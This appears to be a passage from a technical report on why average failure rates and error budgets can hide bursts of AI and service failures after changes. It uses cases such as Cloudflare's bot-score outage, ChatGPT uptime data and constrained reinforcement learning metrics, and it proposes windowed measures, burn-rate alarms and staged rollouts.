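Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on that score. The model depends on a file of features, the traits it uses to make predictions, and Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes.

Cloudflare (2025) explains in its postmortem that engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which part of the database to read, so it started to return duplicates. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the software that loaded it crashed. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but it normally contained about 60 features, so it would have had to more than triple to exceed 200.) Customers' traffic began to fail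 at 11:28. Most of it recovered by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

The same file caused two failures. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic-handling software, and websites on the new version showed error pages. The old version produced no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people. A chart of error messages would show only the first failure.

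The gradual rollout of the database change made the cause harder to find. Every five minutes, the query generated a new file from a part of the database that might or might not have the new permissions. Traffic failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. The staged rollout also didn't limit the damage, because each bad file reached every machine even when only part of the database had changed.

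After the repair, between 14:40 and 15:30, a backlog of login attempts, including retries, overloaded the dashboard that customers use to manage their websites and caused more failures. Anyone looking only at the times might have blamed the restored file for these failures.

Most of the harm was an ordinary web outage, so the case is weak evidence of how often AI systems make bad decisions after a change. But nobody had replaced the model or edited its rules, so a change log also has to include changes to the data a model depends on.

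### When the users change

A failure rate can also rise when the system, its tools and its data stay the same. Suppose a tax assistant breaks its rules in one of every 10,000 conversations with accountants and ten of every 10,000 with members of the public, who leave out more of the details it needs. It handles 19,000 conversations a day with accountants and 1,000 with the public. An advertising campaign then adds 10,000 conversations a day with the public.

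| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants' conversations per day | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Public conversations per day | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Failures per day | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| Failures per 10,000 conversations | 1.45 | 4.3 |

The failure rate nearly triples, although neither group faces a higher risk than before.

With an exposure series for each user group, an analyst can separate a change in the mix of users from a change in risk. Let w be a group's share of conversations and r its failure rate, with w′ and r′ as the values afterwards. Then

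change in overall rate = Σ (w′ − w) × r + Σ w′ × (r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of users, and the second is the effect of changes in risk within each group. In the example, the first sum is 2.85 failures per 10,000 conversations and the second is zero.

The distinction matters most when a release and a new group of users arrive together. Suppose the company also switches to a model that halves the failure rate for both groups. The overall rate after the campaign would be 2.15 per 10,000, still 48% higher than before. Someone who saw only the overall rate would probably want to undo the release, even though it made both groups safer.

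There is some experimental evidence that the type of request matters this much. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also tested their seven models with working tools and simulated customers. In the retail tasks, every model's success rate was 10 to 13 percentage points lower when the request was ambiguous. In the airline tasks, ambiguity made no consistent difference, but success rates were 23 to 31 points lower when customers changed what they wanted. Only 76 tasks in that comparison had changing requests, and they may have been harder in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that on one of their two benchmarks, leaving information out of the user's request hurt performance more than any other type of edit.

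Evidence from real products is harder to find, but Microsoft's study of Windows Vista found a similar effect when later users ran more programs. A test with simulated customers can show that vague requests cause more failures, but it can't show how many vague requests users will make after a launch.

New users don't have to produce a cluster, even if their conversations fail more often. If the tax assistant's extra public conversations arrive over 50 weeks, with the daily number rising by 200 each week, the failure rate still reaches 4.3 per 10,000, but so gradually that no risk window would show much of the rise.

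### Failures that don't need a change

Some of the best-known AI failures have no obvious connection to a change. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Pan and colleagues give a later example, a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a made-up quotation from a court. A model can invent citations at any time, and the harm occurs when someone relies on them without checking.

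Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of any check of the chatbot's answers against the policy, rather than to an update. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to three people a week for 18 months, there would be about 234 failures with no cluster, and the public record might contain only the one that reached a tribunal.

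One could also describe these cases as transitions, since a consultancy that starts writing reports with AI has found a new use for it, and a chatbot's launch is a change. But a wrong answer a year after the launch isn't evidence that failures cluster around launches. Showing that would require comparing failures in the first weeks of use with those in later weeks.

Steady failures can do great harm before anyone corrects them when the people checking a system treat its output as correct. Bajaj's examples include Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, which was in use from 1999. It reported false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon was conventional software, so it isn't evidence about how often AI fails.

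Nobody has measured what share of the harm from AI comes from steady failures. Bajaj found that about half of a small set of incidents were silent, but we can't infer the steady share from that, because updates and standing weaknesses can both cause silent failures as well as obvious ones. One of Bajaj's six failure types is silent by definition, which may also raise the percentage.

Failures with no change behind them could be a large share of the total. Suppose a company's assistant has two violations every day, like assistant A, and also has a bad release once a quarter that adds 60 more over three days, like assistant B's. In a year, the steady weakness causes 730 violations and the four releases cause 240. The bursts would stand out on a daily chart but account for only a quarter of the total. They would reach half only if the company had a release that bad about once a month. However,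 this calculation treats all violations as equally harmful, and a burst of leaked records could easily matter more than a year of clumsy replies.

Even a careful search for failures after changes would miss the 730 steady failures. They occur at the same rate inside and outside the risk windows, so they pull the rate ratio towards 1.

Slow growth is also easy to miss. Suppose that assistant A's failures rise smoothly from two a day to four over a year while its traffic stays the same. The rate goes up by only about 1.3% a week, but the year's total is about 320 higher than it would have been at two a day, which is more than the four bad releases caused. A regression with a time trend would fit this growth as part of the trend and correctly show no cluster. An analyst who reads only the clustering result would miss the larger problem.

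Gradual decline sometimes consists of many small changes that the operator never recorded. *SoK* (2026), a review of reusable skills for AI agents, notes that a skill can stop working as tools, data formats and workflows change around it, even if nobody edits the skill. Liu and colleagues tested remote tool servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, so at least 28% of those working in the first week had stopped by the last. If such losses were independent, an agent that relied on five of the working servers would have less than a one-in-five chance of still having all five. (Servers that companies pay for may well last longer.)

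Each of those servers stopped working at a particular time, often because of an incompatible change. Daily tests, like those for silent model updates, would let an operator date most of these breakdowns and check whether AI failures followed.

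## How averages and violation budgets hide a cluster

Suppose an assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and normally breaks its rules in one of every 10,000, or twice a day. Its operator releases a new model, and for three days the rate rises to ten per 10,000, or 20 violations a day. Over a 30-day month, the total is 27 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 114 violations in 600,000 conversations, an average of 1.9 per 10,000. If the operator's limit is 2 per 10,000, the assistant has stayed within its budget of 120 violations. Yet 60 of the 114 violations, or 53%, happened in those three days, 10% of the month, when the rate was five times the limit.

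More generally, if the failure rate is k times its normal level for a fraction f of the period, and traffic is steady,

average rate = normal rate × (1 + f × (k − 1))

When the limit is twice the normal rate, the assistant meets it as long as f × (k − 1) is no more than 1, where f is the fraction of time that is bad and k is how many times the normal rate violations occur during that time. Over 30 days, violations can therefore occur at 11 times the normal rate for three days, 31 times for one day, or 721 times for one hour. During that hour, about 7% of conversations would contain violations.

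A longer reporting period makes the same burst look smaller. The three bad days raise the monthly average to 1.9 per 10,000, but the quarterly average only to 1.3 and the annual average to 1.07. Fewer violations on ordinary days also allow a worse burst. If the assistant had no violations on the other 27 days, it could have 40 on each of the three bad days and still meet the budget.

### ChatGPT's uptime

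Outages are a real example, because some providers publish daily figures as well as averages. Chu and colleagues calculated that ChatGPT's availability averaged 99.66% between February 2023 and August 2024. It had no outage on 88.85% of days, but on the worst day it was available 77.15% of the time.

Those percentages imply that the downtime was heavily concentrated in a few days. ChatGPT had an outage on about 63 of the period's 565 days. Its availability fell below 90% on five days, which account for at least 33% of all the downtime, and the worst day alone accounts for 12%.

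These figures also discount partial outages, which affect a relatively small share of users. OpenAI counts each minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. Without the discount, ChatGPT's downtime rises from 2,744 minutes to 5,185, and its availability falls to 99.36%. The worst day's 329 minutes could be five and a half hours of major outage or more than 18 hours of partial outage. The discount is a reasonable way to estimate total disruption, but it understates the downtime for users who were cut off during a partial outage.

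Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that in early September 2026, the providers' status pages showed 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai. That is about 467 minutes of downtime for ChatGPT and 778 for claude.ai. ChatGPT's uptime figure would be the same whether those 467 minutes fell on one day or were spread over the 90 days at about five minutes a day.

An OpenAI incident on 3 September lasted 117 minutes. If all of it counted as downtime, it would make up a quarter of ChatGPT's downtime for the 90 days. But it may have counted for much less. The same incident affected four components of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Codex's 90-day uptime was still 100% the next day. OpenAI described the problem as elevated errors, which it may not have classed as an outage.

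Combining components can also make a service look worse than most users find it. In late November 2026, OpenAI reported 99.26% uptime for ChatGPT, lower than the figure for any of its 16 components. Conversations had 99.95%, and the worst component, the agent, had 99.55%. OpenAI's status page gives no rule for combining them, but the figures would make sense if ChatGPT counted as down whenever any component was down. The components' downtime adds up to 0.80% of the period, slightly more than ChatGPT's 0.74%, which would happen if some outages overlapped. Over 90 days, ChatGPT's figure means 16 hours of downtime, while someone who used only conversations would have had about one hour.

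### Splitting a burst and pooling it with other data

The boundary between two reporting periods can split a burst. Suppose the bad release in the first example lasts six days instead of three. If all six days fall in one month, that month has 168 violations and exceeds the budget of 120. If three fall at the end of April and three at the start of May, each month has about 114 and meets its budget. A rolling 30-day window would catch this burst, because at some point it would contain all six days.

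A reorganisation can also split a burst of errors between two teams' budgets. GitLab, a software development platform, gives each team about 20 minutes of errors per 28 days, according to its *Engineering Error Budgets*. If a feature moves to another team on the 15th, its earlier errors count against the old team and its later errors against the new one. Both teams could stay within budget even if the feature's combined errors would have put either of them over. GitLab chose 28 days to match its product reporting, so the window isn't based on how long its failures last.

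Pooling versions has a similar effect during a staged rollout. Suppose the old version has one violation per 10,000 conversations and the new one has ten. The combined rate per 10,000 is 1.45 with 5% of traffic on the new version, 1.9 with 10%, and 3.25 with 25%. An operator who looked only at the combined rate would widen the rollout twice, from 5% to 10% and then to 25%, before the rate exceeded the limit of 2. OpenAI warns that its uptime figures cover all subscription tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

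Weighting by traffic can hide a problem that affects a small group. In one of GitLab's examples, an endpoint (an address to which software sends requests) gets 1,000 requests and is too slow for half of them. Another gets 99,000 and is too slow for 9,000. As GitLab explains, fixing the busier endpoint would help the budget more. Eliminating every slow response from the first endpoint would reduce the overall share of slow responses only from 9.5% to 9%, even though its users get much worse service.

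GitLab's second example is subtler. The target is 99.95%, and the last row is a new calculation.

| Endpoint | Requests | Slow requests | Fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 30 | 99.97% |
| B | 25,000 | 30 | 99.88% |
| Both | 125,000 | 60 | 99.952% |

The endpoints use the same amount of budget, but GitLab recommends working on B because it misses the target. The combined figure meets the target, so anyone who saw only that figure would have no reason to look at B.

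For an AI assistant, the small group might be children, who account for 1% of conversations. If everyone else's conversations have one violation per 10,000, the children's rate could reach 101 per 10,000 before the overall rate reached 2 per 10,000. New groups of users often start as a small share of traffic, so an overall average is least likely to reveal their problems just after they arrive.

Mean durations can also mislead because a few very long incidents raise them. Chu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's incidents took an average of 3.64 hours to resolve, but the median was only 1.32 hours. Across OpenAI's services, about 6% of incidents lasted more than a day, and these alone add at least 1.4 hours to the average. An operator who planned for incidents of three or four hours would overestimate the typical incident and greatly underestimate the worst ones.

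### Using the rest of the budget

A budget can also encourage the change that causes a burst. Under GitLab's policy, a team that stays within its 20-minute budget only has to understand how it used that time. Once it goes over, reliability work takes priority over new features, and three consecutive months over budget may bring further restrictions. Google likewise allows releases while some of the budget remains.

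Suppose the assistant in the first example has 27 ordinary days and uses 54 of its 120 violations. With three days left in the month, its operator decides that the remaining 66 are enough to allow a risky release. The release causes 60 violations, and the month ends within budget. If the budget resets on the first of the month, the operator could do this 12 times a year, and the assistant would spend 36 days at five times the permitted rate without missing a monthly target. Unlike the monthly total, an alarm on the burn rate could catch each burst as it happened.

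Nobody would choose to leak more medical records this week on the grounds that none leaked last week, even though budgets are supposed to permit some risk. Engineers would argue for permitting that risk because a team that never uses its budget may be releasing improvements too slowly.

Exemptions can remove a burst from the figures. GitLab expects short system-wide incidents to have a mostly negligible effect over 28 days, but it will consider adjusting a team's recorded budget use if the effect is significant. This is fair to a team that didn't cause the incident, but the adjusted figure measures the team's work and no longer shows what its users experienced.

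### Signed and cancellation-free violation

Researchers face the same problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In the constrained version, actions also have costs, such as a robot's collisions, and the system has to keep the cost below a limit. One common way to measure its success is to add up the differences between the cost and the limit:

signed violation = Σ (c_t − b)

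Here c_t is the expected cost in round t, and b is the limit. Suppose b is 1, and the expected cost is 0 in nine rounds and 10 in the tenth. The nine good rounds contribute −1 each and the bad one contributes +9, so the signed violation is zero.

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, count only the rounds that exceed the limit:

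cancellation-free violation = Σ max(c_t − b, 0)

The nine good rounds now contribute nothing, so the total is 9. Pandit and colleagues also give the example of a cost that alternates between slightly above and slightly below the limit. Half the rounds break the limit, so the cancellation-free violation keeps growing, but the signed violation stays close to zero however long this continues.

The second formula distinguishes assistant A from assistant B, both introduced at the start of the report. With a limit of two violations a day, both have a signed violation of zero for the month. A's cancellation-free violation is also zero, but B's is 54 because it exceeded the limit by 18 on each of three days.

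An operator shouldn't expect a healthy system to score zero, because the formula uses expected costs, while an operator has only the actual counts, which vary by chance. If violations occur at random and average two a day, the cancellation-free total for 30 days will be about 16. B's 54 is far too high to be explained by chance. But the total would also be 54 if B's three bad days were a week apart, so it can show that failures were concentrated on certain days, but not that those days were close together or followed a change.

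The order of the calculation matters too. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) sums the differences first and then replaces a negative total with zero. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) does the same with an average. Both formulas still let good rounds offset bad ones, so they give zero for the example with nine rounds at 0 and one at 10. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also defines a measure that removes the negative differences before adding, so that safe episodes can't offset earlier violations.

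The choice affects how a system behaves as well as how it scores. Many methods raise the penalty on costs after the running signed total rises and lower it after the total falls, so a period of low costs weakens the penalty. Pandit and colleagues instead reset the penalty each round using only current cost estimates. They tested this in simulations of a drone that had to avoid overshooting its target height and a building that had to stay comfortable. Their method had six to nine times less cancellation-free violation than two methods based on the signed total, and it performed similarly or better on the main task.

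In their main formula, the cost of each round is still an average over possible conditions, so the drone could overshoot badly with heavy loads if it did well with light ones. A second version of the method applies the limit to each condition separately. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) applies it to every step within an episode (one complete run of a task), arguing that a low total for the episode can hide a single step with a very high cost, such as one where a robot hits an obstacle.

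### Low average costs with frequent or severe breaches

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One method, CPO, met the limit with an average cost of 19 across all episodes, but averaged 139 in the worst tenth. That tenth produced nearly three-quarters of the total cost.

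This was the only one of the nine combinations of method and task in which the average hid the problem. In the other eight, the mean was well above 25. The worst episodes were even worse than the means suggested, but a reader could tell from the means alone that those robots were unsafe.

A method can also have a lower average cost but exceed its budget more often. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) added a cost penalty to an existing method. On a simulated running robot with a hidden speed limit, the new method had a lower mean cost but exceeded its budget in 15.8% of episodes, compared with 12.3% for the old one. Its breaches were smaller, at about 13 over budget instead of 20.

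On a four-legged robot, the new method exceeded its budget about half as often as the old one, in 18.4% of episodes instead of 35.6%. But its breaches were about twice as large, so the average excess was about 2.2 for both. Cancellation-free violation therefore has its own weakness, since frequent small breaches and rare large ones can give the same total.

Similar compensation can occur when researchers train language models. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it "safety compensation". They give each response a score, where anything above zero is unsafe. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second response is unsafe.

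Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit didn't make the model safer, because it already met the limit. Training that counted only the positive costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Other researchers have tried stricter constraints. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to individual training examples. In its tests on Llama 2, an average constraint made the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts than a fixed penalty did, but the results varied more from prompt to prompt.

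All these experiments concern failures concentrated in certain episodes or prompts rather than in time. If the dangerous prompts arrive at an even rate, so will the failures. But if a new group of users sends mostly prompts that the model handles badly, a weakness hidden by averaging during training could cause a burst of failures as soon as those users arrive.

### How far a burst moves a published figure

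The table shows how a hypothetical burst would change three figures from public sources. The first measures reliability more than safety. The second comes from Waymo's reports to California for December 2017 to November 2019. The third is Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of how often chatbots failed US users who sought support over self-harm in 2025.

| Figure | Period | Denominator | Value | Hypothetical burst | New value |
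|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uptime | 90 days | minutes | 99.64% | three more hours of major outage | 99.50% |
| Waymo disengagements | two years | thousand miles | 0.083 | one week at ten times the usual rate | 0.090 |
| Chatbot failures over self-harm | one year | conversations seeking support | about 33% | two weeks at twice the usual rate | about 35% |

None of the new values would attract much attention. The last one represents about 150,000 additional failures, but the original estimate is so rough that a difference of one or two percentage points would mean little. A reader could also easily mistake the change in Waymo's figure for ordinary variation.

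Publishing the underlying series helps a great deal. Waymo's disengagements are available by month. A bad week would still be hard to identify in monthly data, but easier than in a single figure for two years.

### The case for averages

One good reason averages are popular is that they are stable. If violations occur at random at two a day, a monthly total will usually be between about 45 and 75. Daily counts are far noisier. A day with at least four violations, twice the average, will occur about four times a month when nothing is wrong. An operator who investigated every such day would soon lose patience and might miss a real problem.

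Averages also make systems easier to compare if the definitions match. ChatGPT's uptime was 99.66% in Chu and colleagues' data and 99.26% in November 2026, but this doesn't show that it became less reliable. The later figure covers 16 components, and OpenAI may have combined them differently.

For some decisions, the average is enough. A customer who is equally likely to write to an assistant at any time of the month faces an expected risk of one in 10,000 with either A or B. If every violation does the same harm, and none affects the harm done by another, the total harm is the number of violations multiplied by the harm of each, regardless of when they occur.

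Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a cumulative budget natural for fuel or total exposure, where using less today leaves more for tomorrow, but less suitable for limits that apply at every moment, such as the force on a joint. Resting a knee one day doesn't make it safe to exceed the maximum force the next.

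The alternative from Milosevic and colleagues is based on the chance of continuing without being stopped by a violation. They also prove that this chance can stay the same while the total cost grows without limit. An operator who replaced a total with this measure could therefore miss that growth, and would do better to keep both.

### When the same average does different harm

Harm often depends on how many failures happen at once. Suppose human reviewers can correct ten violations a day before customers act on them. They catch both of A's daily violations, so no customer is harmed. On each of B's three bad days, they catch ten and miss ten, and 30 customers are harmed in total. Both assistants had the same number of violations, but all of B's fell on three days, when the reviewers couldn't use their spare capacity from the other 27.

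Failures may also happen together in systems that are supposed to back each other up. A company might use Claude when ChatGPT is down, for example. If their outages were independent, the 90-day uptimes from September 2026 would put both down at once for only about three minutes in those 90 days. On 3 September, an OpenAI incident overlapped with an Anthropic one for 78 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some requests probably still worked during the overlap, but the gap is large. Neither company has named a cause, and the overlap could be a coincidence.

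The company would have had little warning from older data. In data up to August 2024, Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers, and they suggested using one provider as a backup for another. Each provider's average uptime is the same whether or not its outages coincide with a competitor's.

An average is a good forecast only if the conditions behind it continue. A's operator can expect about 60 violations next month if nothing changes. B's operator has the same monthly figure, but could expect none in a month without releases and 180 in a month with three equally bad releases.

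## Measures, alarms and release rules that expose a cluster

An operator can keep the monthly average and use the same failure log to calculate several other figures that show the bursts it hides. All of these figures get noisier as failures become rarer, some much sooner than others.

### The worst hour, day and week

Ten seconds of downtime every hour and six hours once a quarter add up to about the same total. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes windowed user-uptime, a measure Google uses to distinguish these two patterns in Gmail, Drive and its other office products.

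The calculation counts the service as up for a user from each successful request until that user's next request, and as down from each failed request until the next. Suppose a user's request succeeds at 9:00, fails at 9:10, 9:12 and 9:14, and succeeds at 9:20 and 9:25. The service was up for 15 of the 25 minutes, or 60%. Only half of the requests succeeded, because the user kept retrying after the first failure. If the next request comes at 11:00, the gap counts as neither up nor down, since Gmail treats a user as inactive after 30 minutes without a request. Google then divides the total uptime of all users by their total active time, which stops heavy users from dominating the result. In one of Google's datasets, 1% of users made 62% of the requests.

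The program then slides a one-hour window across the whole month, calculates availability at every position and keeps the lowest value. It repeats this for other window lengths, from one minute to the full month, where the result is the monthly average. In an example from Hauer and colleagues, availability averaged 99.991% over a quarter but was about 92% in the worst minute. The lowest value rose quickly only for windows longer than about two hours, which suggests a single two-hour episode. If availability stayed near 92% throughout and use was typical, that episode caused about four-fifths of the quarter's downtime.

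Google Drive and Hangouts once had the same monthly average. The windowed curves showed that Hangouts had had one four-hour episode, while Drive had had many short ones that would continue until engineers fixed the cause.

For safety violations, the operator can use the windowing step to find the highest number of violations per 10,000 conversations in any window of a given length. The uptime step doesn't apply, because an assistant isn't "down" after it breaks a rule once.

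| Window | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 10 |
| 3 days | 1 | 10 |
| 7 days | 1 | 4.3 |
| 14 days | 1 | 2.1 |
| 30 days | 1 | 1 |

B's worst rate starts to fall after three days, which is how long its burst lasted. The table doesn't show when the burst happened or what preceded it, so the operator should also record the start of each worst window and compare it with the change log. Hauer and colleagues use only windows that lie wholly inside the reporting period, so a burst that runs past the end of a month can still be split between two reports. Letting windows begin in the previous month solves this problem.

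Failure rates in short windows are very noisy when failures are rare. If violations arrive at random and average two a day, the worst day of the month will usually have five or six. If there are only two violations in the month, the worst hour has a rate at least 360 times the average, whatever the cause. To judge whether a worst value is unusual, the analyst can scatter the same failures at random 10,000 times, in proportion to traffic, and compare the observed worst value with the worst value from each run.

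### Rates by time since a change, version and user group

The operator can also use the change log to group the year's days by the number of days since the last change, then divide the failures in each group by the use in that group. A chart of these failure rates shows whether they peak on the first day, build up slowly or never fall back, which a single rate ratio can't show.

It also splits the data into small groups. The company in the earlier example had 12 releases and 100 failures in a year, with 60 of the failures outside the seven-day windows. At the failure rate outside those windows, the 12 release days should have about 2.6 failures in total, and so should the 12 days that each come one day after a release. A given group would have six or more failures by chance about 5% of the time. With seven groups, there is a 28% chance that at least one reaches six even if releases are harmless.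 Combining days 1–2 into one group and days 3–6 into another reduces the noise.

Rates by version and by user group can also mislead when they rest on few conversations. If children account for 1% of 600,000 monthly conversations and violate at the usual rate of one in 10,000, the operator should expect 0.6 violations a month from them. There is a 12% chance of two or more, which would look like at least three times the normal rate. If the children's true rate were five times normal, about 5% of months would still have no violations. An operator can pool several months for a small group, but should keep versions separate, because a new version's failures are easily lost in the combined figure.

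The share of changes followed by failure is easier to explain to a board of directors. But if an assistant has two random violations a day, 86% of changes will be followed by at least one violation within 24 hours. The operator therefore has to count only changes followed by an unusual number of failures, or changes that engineers have identified as the cause. The share is also imprecise when there are few releases. Three bad releases out of 12 is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 57%. It also depends on how the company divides its work into releases. If the same work is split into 120 small releases and three are bad, the share falls to 2.5%, although users may have suffered just as much. It is safer to publish the number of bad changes and the harm they did as well.

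### How often, how far and how long

Frequent small breaches and rare large ones can have the same total, so it helps to report frequency and depth separately. For reinforcement learning, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) similarly measures how often a system breaks its safety limit during training and how quickly it gets back within the limit, which it calls time-to-safety. The paper's figures describe training, but both measures can also be applied to deployed products.

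Frequency alone would be badly misleading. Here is B's month beside that of an assistant whose violations have the same average frequency but occur at random, with a limit of two a day.

| Measure | Assistant B | Random violations |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 2 | 2 |
| Days above the limit | 3 | about 10 |
| Average excess on those days | 18 | about 1.7 |

Anyone who looked only at the number of days above the limit would think that B was the safer of the two.

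Time to recover runs from the onset of the fault until the failure rate returns to normal. When failures are rare, it's hard to tell a successful repair from a lucky week. If a fault has raised failures from one a week to five, the operator needs a little over four days without a failure before the chance of such a gap at the higher rate falls below 5%. Confirming that the rate is back to one a week, rather than two, would take far longer.

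### Burn-rate alarms

All these figures measure past events. To cut a burst short, somebody has to know about it while it is still happening.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* bases its alarms on the burn rate:

burn rate = observed failure rate ÷ budgeted failure rate

share of budget used = burn rate × length of window ÷ length of budget period

One hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 2% of a 30-day error budget (14.4 × 1 hour ÷ 720 hours). Google recommends three alarms as a starting point.

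| Burn rate | Budget used | Long window | Short window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | page |
| 6 | 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | page |
| 1 | 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | ticket |

A page interrupts an engineer at once, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. An alarm goes off only when the burn rate is above the threshold in both its long and short windows. The long window prevents a brief spike from setting off the alarm, and the short one turns it off soon after the failures stop.

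These settings would respond slowly to the burst that opened the previous section. That assistant had a limit of two violations per 10,000 conversations, normally had one, and had ten for three days after a release. Its burn rate was therefore 0.5 before the release and 5 afterwards. Five is below both 14.4 and 6, so neither page goes out. After t hours of the burst, the average burn rate over the last three days is

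[0.5 × (72 − t) + 5 × t] ÷ 72

This reaches 1 when t is 8, so the ticket opens after about eight hours. If the assistant had no violations before the release, the ticket would open after 14.4 hours. The short window does not delay the ticket, because its average passes 1 within the first hour. Google's sample code for the same method also has a ticket alarm for a burn rate of 3 over 24 hours, which the table of recommended settings omits. That alarm would go off after about 13 hours.

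By the time the burst ends, it has used half of the month's budget and nobody has been paged. If the release went out at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the ticket would open at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and an engineer who read it at 9 a.m. on Monday would be 63 hours into a 72-hour burst. An operator could turn the three-day ticket into a page for the first week after any change. The operator could also calculate the burn rate for each version separately. With 5% of traffic on the new version, that version's burn rate is 5, but the combined rate is only about 0.7, so no alarm based on the combined rate would ever go off.

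The arithmetic is based on violations arriving steadily, as they roughly would in a service with millions of conversations a day. An assistant with 20,000 conversations a day has about 833 an hour, so three violations in an hour are enough to exceed a burn rate of 14.4. Violations average 0.8 an hour during the burst, so three would almost certainly fall within one hour at some point in the three days and trigger the page by chance. In normal months, chance would also cause a false page roughly once every five months, which seems acceptable.

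False pages become a serious nuisance when a service has much less traffic. Google's example is a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where a single failed request uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and pages someone immediately. (Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, but one failure in ten is only 100 times the budgeted rate.) Google suggests remedies such as sending artificial requests, monitoring several small services as one, and having the software retry failed requests. These suit AI systems less well, because test prompts that all pass will dilute the failures of real users, and a retry can fix a request that timed out but can't undo the leak of a record.

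Some targets are so loose that the one-hour page can never go off. If an agent is supposed to complete 90% of its tasks, failing all of them gives a burn rate of only 10, which is below the page's threshold. Alarms also miss failures that nobody has noticed. Reviewers who read 200 of each day's 20,000 conversations would expect to see 0.6 violations during the whole three-day burst, with a 55% chance of seeing none.

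### What a small first stage can find

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad release even before anyone detects it. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests, but because it receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises to only 1%. Google suggests pausing or reversing the rollout automatically when the error rates of the old and new versions differ too much.

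Rare failures are a different matter. If a failure occurs once in every 1/p requests, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a failure of one in 100,000, n is about 300,000. A first stage with 10,000 requests a day would take 30 days.

| Length of first stage | Requests | Chance of at least one failure |
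|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 10% |
| 7 days | 70,000 | 50% |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 95% |

If those 10,000 requests are 5% of the total, the full release will produce two such failures a day. A week-long first stage therefore has an even chance of missing a fault that will later cause about 60 failures a month.

A single failure doesn't show that the new version is worse, either. Suppose the operator knows that the old version fails once in 100,000 requests, and the new one in fact fails twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about 900,000 requests, or 90 days. All these figures also assume that someone recognises every failure. If reviewers check only a tenth of the requests, each test takes ten times as long, so 30 days become 300.

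Targeted testing can take far fewer requests when the operator knows where to look. If the failure happens only in questions about medicines, and those make up one request in 1,000, then one medicines question in 100 goes wrong. About 300 test questions on medicines would give the same 95% chance of catching the failure as 300,000 ordinary requests. But this method finds only failures that somebody thought to test for.

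### Waiting, reversing and retesting

A waiting period between stages gives slow faults time to appear. It has to be longer than people take to notice a failure, which was more than 32 hours for Azure's slow fault and weeks for some of the AI faults described earlier. But long waits can make rollouts overlap. If each of four stages takes a week, a company that releases every two weeks will always have two rollouts under way. Google strongly advises against this because overlapping rollouts can contaminate each other's results.

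Undoing a change quickly can limit the harm from problems that a short wait misses. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recommend preparing a "Big Red Button", one simple action that undoes a change, before making any risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer responsible unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread. They also recommend testing recovery methods in advance. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, an attempt to shed load caused a cascading failure instead of fixing the problem.

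The assistant with the three-day burst would have had about seven violations instead of 60 if its release had been reversed as soon as the ticket opened, after eight hours. But reversal doesn't suit every change, and different changes also need different tests beforehand.

| Change | What to retest | What reversal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model swap | old and new models on the same inputs | restore the old model, if its provider still offers it |
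| Tool or API change | calls to the new interface, including errors and timeouts | restore the old tool, if its owner still runs it |
| Policy update | questions whose correct answer has changed | restore the old instructions, but not the old policy |
| New user population | requests like those the new users will make | close the system to them again |

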